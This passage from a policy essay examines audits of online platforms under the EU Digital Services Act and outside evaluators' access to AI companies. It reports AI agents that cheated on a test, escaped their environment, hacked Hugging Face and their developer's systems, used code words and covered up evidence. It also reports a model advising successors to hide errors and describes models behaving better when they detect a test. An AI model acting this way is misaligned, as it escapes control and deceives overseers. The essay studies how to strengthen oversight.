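| Avoiding manipulative design | 26% | 5% |
| Publishing yearly figures on content moderation | 31% | 22% |
| Telling people who report content what was decided | 15% | 43% |
| Giving priority to reports from approved expert bodies | 0% | 23% |

Platforms appear to have corrected many of the faults that auditors found in the first year. They mostly corrected faults that a new template or a redesigned page could fix, and did worse on duties that require answering people promptly every day. KPMG also warned that there was little evidence so far that the corrections to content moderation would last.

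Some of the overall fall in negative opinions, from 11% to 6%, may not reflect real improvement. Four services had their first audit in 2025, so the two figures cover different groups of services. The figures also leave out duties on which auditors gave no opinion, so the percentage can fall even if nothing changes at the platforms. For example, if auditors gave negative opinions on 11 of 100 duties in the first year, then declined to give an opinion on five of those 11 in the second year and left the rest unchanged, six of the remaining 95 opinions would be negative, or 6%.

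Auditors do decline in this way. Albert (2025) explains in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that many belong to an industry group that often advises withholding an opinion where the European Commission is already investigating the platform. They say they do this because the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects that they also fear contradicting it. As a result, the audit can lack an opinion on the duties that worry the regulator most.

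The audits of X, formerly Twitter, show how this can hide problems that an earlier audit found. In the first round, X's auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the guidance and gave X negative opinions on its duties to assess and reduce the risks its service creates for society. FTI found basic gaps, including in how X had assessed its recommendation system and advertising. X refused to carry out the recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, and then hired a different auditor, BDO, which followed the guidance. In 2025 X received no negative opinion on any individual duty. Changing auditors is legal, and Albert notes that some other EU rules even require it. But if X still had every gap that FTI found, the new audit would not have shown it.

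The share of services with a negative overall verdict hardly changed, from 16 of 19 in 2024 to 19 of 23 in 2025. These verdicts are too coarse to show progress. If one failed duty is enough for a negative verdict, a platform with 50 duties and a 6% chance of failing each would get a negative verdict about 95% of the time. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions to the highest share of any service, perhaps partly because its auditor graded whole articles of the Act at once and KPMG applied each grade to every duty in the article.

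The third round was still coming out when *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed it on 1 December 2026. In that round, FTI rated the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, because the site still refuses to verify users' ages across the whole service. Pornhub argues that age checks would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Because Pornhub is refusing deliberately, another audit with the same result is unlikely to change its position.

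Most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. The guidelines gave auditors and platforms a common standard, which the first round of audits had lacked. In that round, Albert found, auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks, and they gave vague, procedural advice. They could hardly do much else without a standard, but a platform can satisfy such an audit by improving its paperwork.

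Campaigners who read the platforms' own risk assessments saw less progress. Liberties, a civil liberties group, compared the first two rounds and found no meaningful change in how platforms addressed threats to elections and public debate. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law analyzed three rounds and concluded that the assessments were unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability in their current form (EDRi, *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*, 2026).

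An audit can also miss a risk that the platform has left out of its assessment. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X got the platform's AI chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real people, including at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok as a risk. In its 2026 assessment, X acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but according to Scott and Jahangir it treated the problem mostly as one of images made elsewhere.

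### Changes that followed enforcement

The most specific changes in how platforms behave have come from the Commission's own investigations. KPMG counted 58 formal requests for information, 15 of which led to investigations. As a result, TikTok withdrew a rewards programme from the EU and LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target people using sensitive personal data.

Meta agreed to bigger changes. Reporting illegal content on Facebook or Instagram currently takes between 11 and 20 clicks, and Meta has promised to cut this to two at most, according to Punto Informatico's *DSA*. Meta contested the Commission's preliminary findings of October 2025 for about a year before agreeing to the changes, and has four months to make them or risk a fine. Its auditors, by contrast, had declined to give either service an overall opinion in 2025 because so many investigations were open.

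These examples don't prove that the audits were useless. The Commission can read them, and an audit may help it decide where to look. But a platform that ignores its auditor faces no automatic penalty, while the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Chinese marketplace Temu had not published its first audit by December 2025, according to KPMG, and in May 2026 the Commission fined it €200 million for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. In October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's plan to correct some of its violations, on condition that an independent auditor checks that Temu has carried it out (Fakti's *EC* gives the terms). That audit may be more useful than a general one because it covers a narrow question and a regulator is waiting for the result.

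The regime will soon cover ChatGPT directly, because the Commission designated it as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Temu still had no published audit 18 months after its designation in May 2024. If ChatGPT takes as long, its first audit will not be published until 2028, and a second to compare it with will take about another year.

### Government tests of frontier models

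The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test the most capable AI models, sometimes before release. Developers give the institutes access voluntarily. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of weaknesses the two institutes had reported and the changes the company had made in response. OpenAI said it had fixed two security flaws in an AI agent within one business day. Anthropic said it had restructured some of its safeguards against misuse after testers found a way round them.

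Fixes like these are much faster than anything in the prison record, probably because the testers reported a specific fault that the developer's own engineers could correct. But the evidence comes from the developers, who chose which fixes to describe. They are unlikely to publicise a weakness they were told about and left open, so their accounts cannot show what share of findings they acted on.

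A flaw fixed in one version of a product should stay fixed in that version. But developers replace their models within months, and a safeguard that worked on one model may not work on the next. To find out whether the fixes last, the institutes would have to repeat the original attacks on each new model and publish how many still succeeded.

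## What the evidence implies for audit access to AI deployments

Government institutes test AI models but see little of the companies that build them. In 2026 a few outside examiners were given more access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent several days in OpenAI's offices investigating an attack by the company's own AI agents, and later placed a team inside Anthropic. These arrangements are too recent to show whether they will change how the companies behave, but the evidence from prisons, factories and banks suggests which terms of access are worth arguing over.

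### What examiners may see and publish

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were trying to cheat in a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI technology. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI set the terms. The researchers could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, for six days in all. They could examine only the week of the attack, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months. The investigation did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure or the company's repair work (noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*). OpenAI could also remove non-public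 information from the report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside a company continuously, with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the METR team on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. METR is in the highest, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest.

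OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit research lab; and Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models. The table compares five of the arrangements at the two companies.

| Arrangement | Scale | What examiners can see | Limits on publication |
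|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Material for a narrow review | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Agreed models, periods and claims, and staff whom OpenAI authorises | OpenAI can request redactions |
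| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, and selected internal tests with their records | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing on models used only inside the company |
| METR on the Hugging Face attack | Three people for six days | Logs from one week, on site only | OpenAI could redact non-public information |

The terms of OpenAI's embedded assessment programme are narrower than what the company promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the programme falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. In a statement reported in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers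 worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

The companies chose the examiners in every case, and the examiners cannot fine a company or stop a release. A bad finding therefore matters only if the public, the company's board or a regulator acts on it. Transluce will at least give its full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord in September that commits them to independent evaluation, but the accord is voluntary.

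The law gives outside inspection some force. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and it can fine the developer. The EU's code of practice for these models requires signatories to undergo independent external evaluation, as far as they can find qualified assessors, but signing is voluntary (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). In the United States, Illinois law will not require audits until 2028. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for mandatory testing by outside experts and for a government agency that could block dangerous models (The Decoder). Unless Congress creates such an agency, an American company that ignores its evaluators risks mainly embarrassment and lawsuits. California sued OpenAI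 in November over the Hugging Face attack and what the state's attorney general counted as dozens of similar losses of control (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

### When the model knows it is being tested

Hospital staff clean their hands more often while an auditor is in sight. An AI model can also behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, which found that awareness of evaluation and oversight changes how models behave, and that as training goes on, models can increasingly favour what a grader seems to want over what the user asked for.

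The difference between test and real use matters most when evaluators compare successive models. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but in only 0.1% of the tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests and treats the rest as real, evaluators will record misbehaviour in about 0.5% of them, a quarter of the true rate. Suppose the next model behaves just as badly in real use but recognises 95% of the tests. Evaluators will record about 0.2%, and the developer could announce that misbehaviour has more than halved.

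Logs of what models did in ordinary work are the closest equivalent of the satellite data Zou used, which recorded pollution on unmonitored days too. METR's assessment at OpenAI will include records from the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo will examine whether models have tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use. Both are much better placed to find hidden misbehaviour than someone who can only put test questions to a finished model.

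Neither assessment covers what models do for the public, and METR cannot see customer data at Anthropic. Customers have good reason to want this privacy, but it keeps evaluators from seeing the largest record of how models behave outside tests. Evaluators could recover some of that evidence without reading anyone's conversations if the company ran their automated searches across the logs, returned only counts, and sent the most worrying cases to a small cleared team. METR has asked to do something similar with training data, using classifiers to find out how often an incident had happened before (The Decoder).

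Examiners can also measure the presence effect directly, which they cannot do with a prison. They can give the same model the same task thousands of times and randomly choose which versions contain hints of a test, such as an invented company name or a suspiciously neat set of files. If the model misbehaves more when the hints are missing, the difference is a lower limit on the presence effect, because the model may still recognise some of the versions without hints as tests.

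People can also behave differently for evaluators. Transluce's pilot begins in early December and lasts six weeks, so OpenAI's staff know when it starts and ends. They could postpone a risky experiment until it ended, as Chinese power plants postponed production until inspectors had left. Records from the months before and after the pilot would show this, if Transluce could see them.

### Checking whether companies fixed what examiners found

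Prisons in England and Wales accepted most inspection recommendations but carried out fewer than half. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for AI companies. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published a plan to strengthen its security and its response to incidents, but the terms of METR's inspection kept it from assessing the repairs. If OpenAI and METR announced a date now for a second visit, the company would have a deadline and the public could learn whether it had carried out the plan.

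Two current arrangements could produce the first lists of repeat findings. SecureBio has published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the next. If Anthropic approves publication, SecureBio could state which of its earlier criticisms still apply. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, and Transluce has promised to report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. If Transluce also listed each finding from the pilot and its status a few months later, readers could judge whether the pilot had changed anything.

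A list of this kind would have to carry over from one model to the next. A finding that a model lies about finished work loses most of its value once the company replaces that model. But a finding that the company's tests failed to detect such lies remains useful, because the company may use the same tests on the next model. The list could give only the subject, date and status of any weakness that attackers could still exploit.

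Evaluators also need to find out whether a company has fixed a weakness or only the examples it was shown. Suppose they find 40 harmless test cases that get past a safeguard, show the company 20 chosen at random, and withhold the rest. Six months later they try all 40 on the current model. If 2 of the disclosed cases and 3 of the withheld ones still work, the repair was general. If 2 and 15 still work, the company has mostly blocked the cases it knew about. This would be the AI version of ritual compliance, and a retest of only the disclosed cases would miss it. The method is unsuitable for dangerous weaknesses, which evaluators should report at once and in full.

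A follow-up on a known date is not enough by itself, as Pentonville's relapse after its 2023 review showed. Evaluators with continuing access to an AI deployment could follow up without warning, at almost no extra cost if their tests are automated.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

In Gujarat, auditors reported pollution far more accurately when a central fund paid them, a lottery assigned them to factories and engineers secretly repeated some of their readings. AI companies now pick their own examiners, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system, but payment varies. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI, though OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and office space. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the evaluation work. Anthropic has also discussed pilots in which non-profits would use their own funding (Tom's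 Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

Accenture also has a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators objected to such ties in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The signatories may compete with Accenture for this work, but the Gujarat results support their argument, since the same audit firms were more honest when the factory was not their client.

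Refusing a developer's money removes only some of the pressure on an evaluator, which still needs the developer's permission to see the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this dependence can make evaluators soften their conclusions. METR acknowledges in a footnote to its report on the Hugging Face attack that its work depends on good relationships with companies. The report was still severe enough to embarrass OpenAI, so dependence does not always silence an evaluator. But outsiders cannot see which questions an evaluator decided not to press.

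A fund modelled on Gujarat's could collect a fixed fee from every large developer, assign evaluators by lottery and pay a second team to repeat a fifth of the tests. If each of the six companies in the White House accord paid $3 million a year, the fund would have $18 million a year. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year, so its fee would be at most 1.5% of that.

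The lottery would be harder to arrange than the money, because there are few qualified organisations and they specialise. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. Drawing lots between a specialist in biological weapons and a specialist in deceptive models would be pointless. A lottery might work for more routine checks, such as whether the model on sale is the one the evaluators tested.

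The Gujarat evidence is also limited here because it does not isolate the effect of independent payment and because the regulator there could close factories. Honest reports about an AI company might change little if nobody with power over the company acted on them. Brundage and colleagues recommend research on who should pay for audits and do not endorse any one arrangement, which is reasonable given how little evidence there is.

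### Working inside the company

Anthropic compared METR's team to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). But the New York Fed's resident examiners often deferred to their banks, so the comparison is less reassuring than Anthropic may have intended. METR could be under more pressure to defer, because Anthropic invited it and presumably could end the arrangement, which a bank cannot do with its regulator's examiners.

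The right to publish protects METR and matters more here than formal power. Anthropic cannot block METR's conclusions, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text. METR could still weaken its own findings through internal vetting, as the New York Fed did, so it would be sensible to have colleagues who don't work in Anthropic's offices rate the severity of findings.

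Short stays, by contrast, can leave inspectors knowing too little. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, said the team's view of it changed in major ways over the six days. They learned about the agents' complex organisation only on the last day. Anyone who left after the two days OpenAI first offered would have written a different report. Replacing some of an embedded team every year might preserve its knowledge while limiting friendships, although no study described here has tested this.

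Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that such a team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and anything it did not reach would go unreviewed. His firm works in AI security and may benefit from demand for more auditing, but his point is sound. The terms of access make it more important that evaluators choose for themselves what to read.

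Evaluators also need staff to tell them where to look, as care home inspectors do. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. At OpenAI, Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom the company has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages.

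According to Mowshowitz, Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Prison inspectors at Brook House followed a similar triangulation rule. Apollo's rule is better in one way, because Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something. But an employee who knows that OpenAI will see a claim has a reason not to make it. Evaluators would probably learn more from a confidential channel for employees, with protection against dismissal, than from another month of access to documents.

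### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of the institutions studied here change slowly. Six months after an inspection, a prison has the same walls and many of the same officers, whereas a developer can replace a model within weeks, or change its behavior by loosening a filter or connecting a new tool. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose yearly or half-yearly reviews of slow-moving things such as governance, a fresh review after each major release or incident, and automated monitoring of the rest. By this reasoning, a visit every two or three years, the usual interval for English prisons, would be nearly useless for checking a model but tolerable for checking some of the company's habits.

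AI companies can keep much better records than prisons, because they can store every message an agent sent and every command it ran. By Ball and Knoepfle's reasoning, this makes access to logs more valuable than surprise.

Reviewers can be misled even when they have complete logs. METR's three-person team had six days to review more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long transcripts, far too many to read, so they used AI models to analyse them. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the rogue agents' own reasoning often misled these models. The agents had invented code words and covered up evidence. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had begun during training to leave instructions advising its successors to hide errors. A company or its models may therefore deceive reviewers, and some of the reviewers'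 tools may share the models' weaknesses.

The ability to copy a model helps examiners more than anything else on this list. In a secure environment, they can remove a copy's safeguards, attack it repeatedly and restart it without harming anyone. They can also run randomised experiments on a single model, whereas a study of prisons would need years to collect enough prisons. But the copy must match the model the public uses. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking this with statistical signatures, which compare the outputs of the audited model with those of the model on sale.

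An AI evaluator also has less experience to draw on than a prison inspector, who has seen dozens of other prisons and knows what a decent one looks like. Only a few companies have the most capable models, so an evaluator has few similar companies to compare. Their engineers understand the models better than any visitor does, so the evaluator may not know which question to ask. Brundage and colleagues estimate that there are only a few hundred dedicated evaluation staff worldwide. The small number of developers also rules out anything like the American lottery of 13,251 workplaces, so researchers may never measure precisely whether audits make AI companies safer. Within each company, though, they can randomise which findings get a return check or which safeguards evaluators test.

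### Objections to deeper access

Developers worry that auditors will leak valuable secrets or let someone steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A thief with the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. At least two leading AI companies have already lost research secrets to theft, according to Brundage and colleagues. They propose keeping the material where it is and bringing the auditor to it, on monitored company devices or in secure rooms, with legal penalties for leaks. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, pointed out in The Indian Express that outside safety experts already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems whose owners also have secrets to protect.

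Some developers would prefer auditors to test a model only by sending it questions and reading the answers. Casper and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that this "black-box" access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Access to a model's internals allows stronger attacks and closer analysis of why it gave an answer, and access to training records and internal tests shows auditors where to look. They also described technical, physical and legal safeguards that could keep the security risk of this access small. Their case is strengthened by the fact that a model that recognises a test can give good answers that don't reflect how it behaves otherwise.

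Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two further reasons not to rely on tests of the finished model. A model can do serious harm inside the company before its release, as OpenAI's agents did, and the risk depends partly on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Apollo performs such evaluations and benefits from deeper access, but the Hugging Face attack strongly supports its first point.

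Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that a company can give more access where more is at stake and readers can tell how much an audit proves. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Access | What the audit would miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months of testing one system from outside, with some internal information | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
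| 2, moderate | Months of work, with partial access to models' internals, decision records and staff interviews | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous access for several independent teams, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading detection | Several million dollars a year |

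The paper recommends the first level for all leading developers and the second, soon, for the most advanced. If developers and others invest in the necessary tools, the third may become feasible in 2027 and the fourth later. METR's access at Anthropic has elements of the third level, such as a team that works alongside staff. But it excludes model architecture, whereas the third level would require the auditors' authority to cover everything. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would carry out such audits.

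The cost of an audit is a weak objection for the largest companies, given what they already spend, but a small developer might be unable to afford even $300,000. Basing fees on the size of the company or the capability of its models would help. Auditors' time is scarcer than money, so the few qualified teams should concentrate on the riskiest models, just as OSHA could have prevented more injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect.

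Privacy is harder to resolve, because the most informative logs belong to users who never agreed to an audit. Automated searches let people read fewer conversations, but someone still has to check whether the flagged cases are real. Companies could begin by auditing their own employees' use of models, which involves fewer outsiders and covers the period before release, when some of the worst failures may happen.

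The most serious objection is that audits can give false reassurance. An auditor can report truthfully that a company's main product is safe while a riskier model operates elsewhere in the company. The outdated "good" rating at Whorlton Hall carried the same danger. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit state its level and assumptions, and that its conclusions lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. These conditions would help regulators and insurers, but companies will probably leave them out of their advertisements.

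Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. Under the present terms, OpenAI can decline a request from Transluce, and Transluce can report the refusal but does not have to draw any conclusion from it. If refusals counted against the company, hiding a problem by refusing access would worsen its audit result even when the auditor never found out what the problem was.
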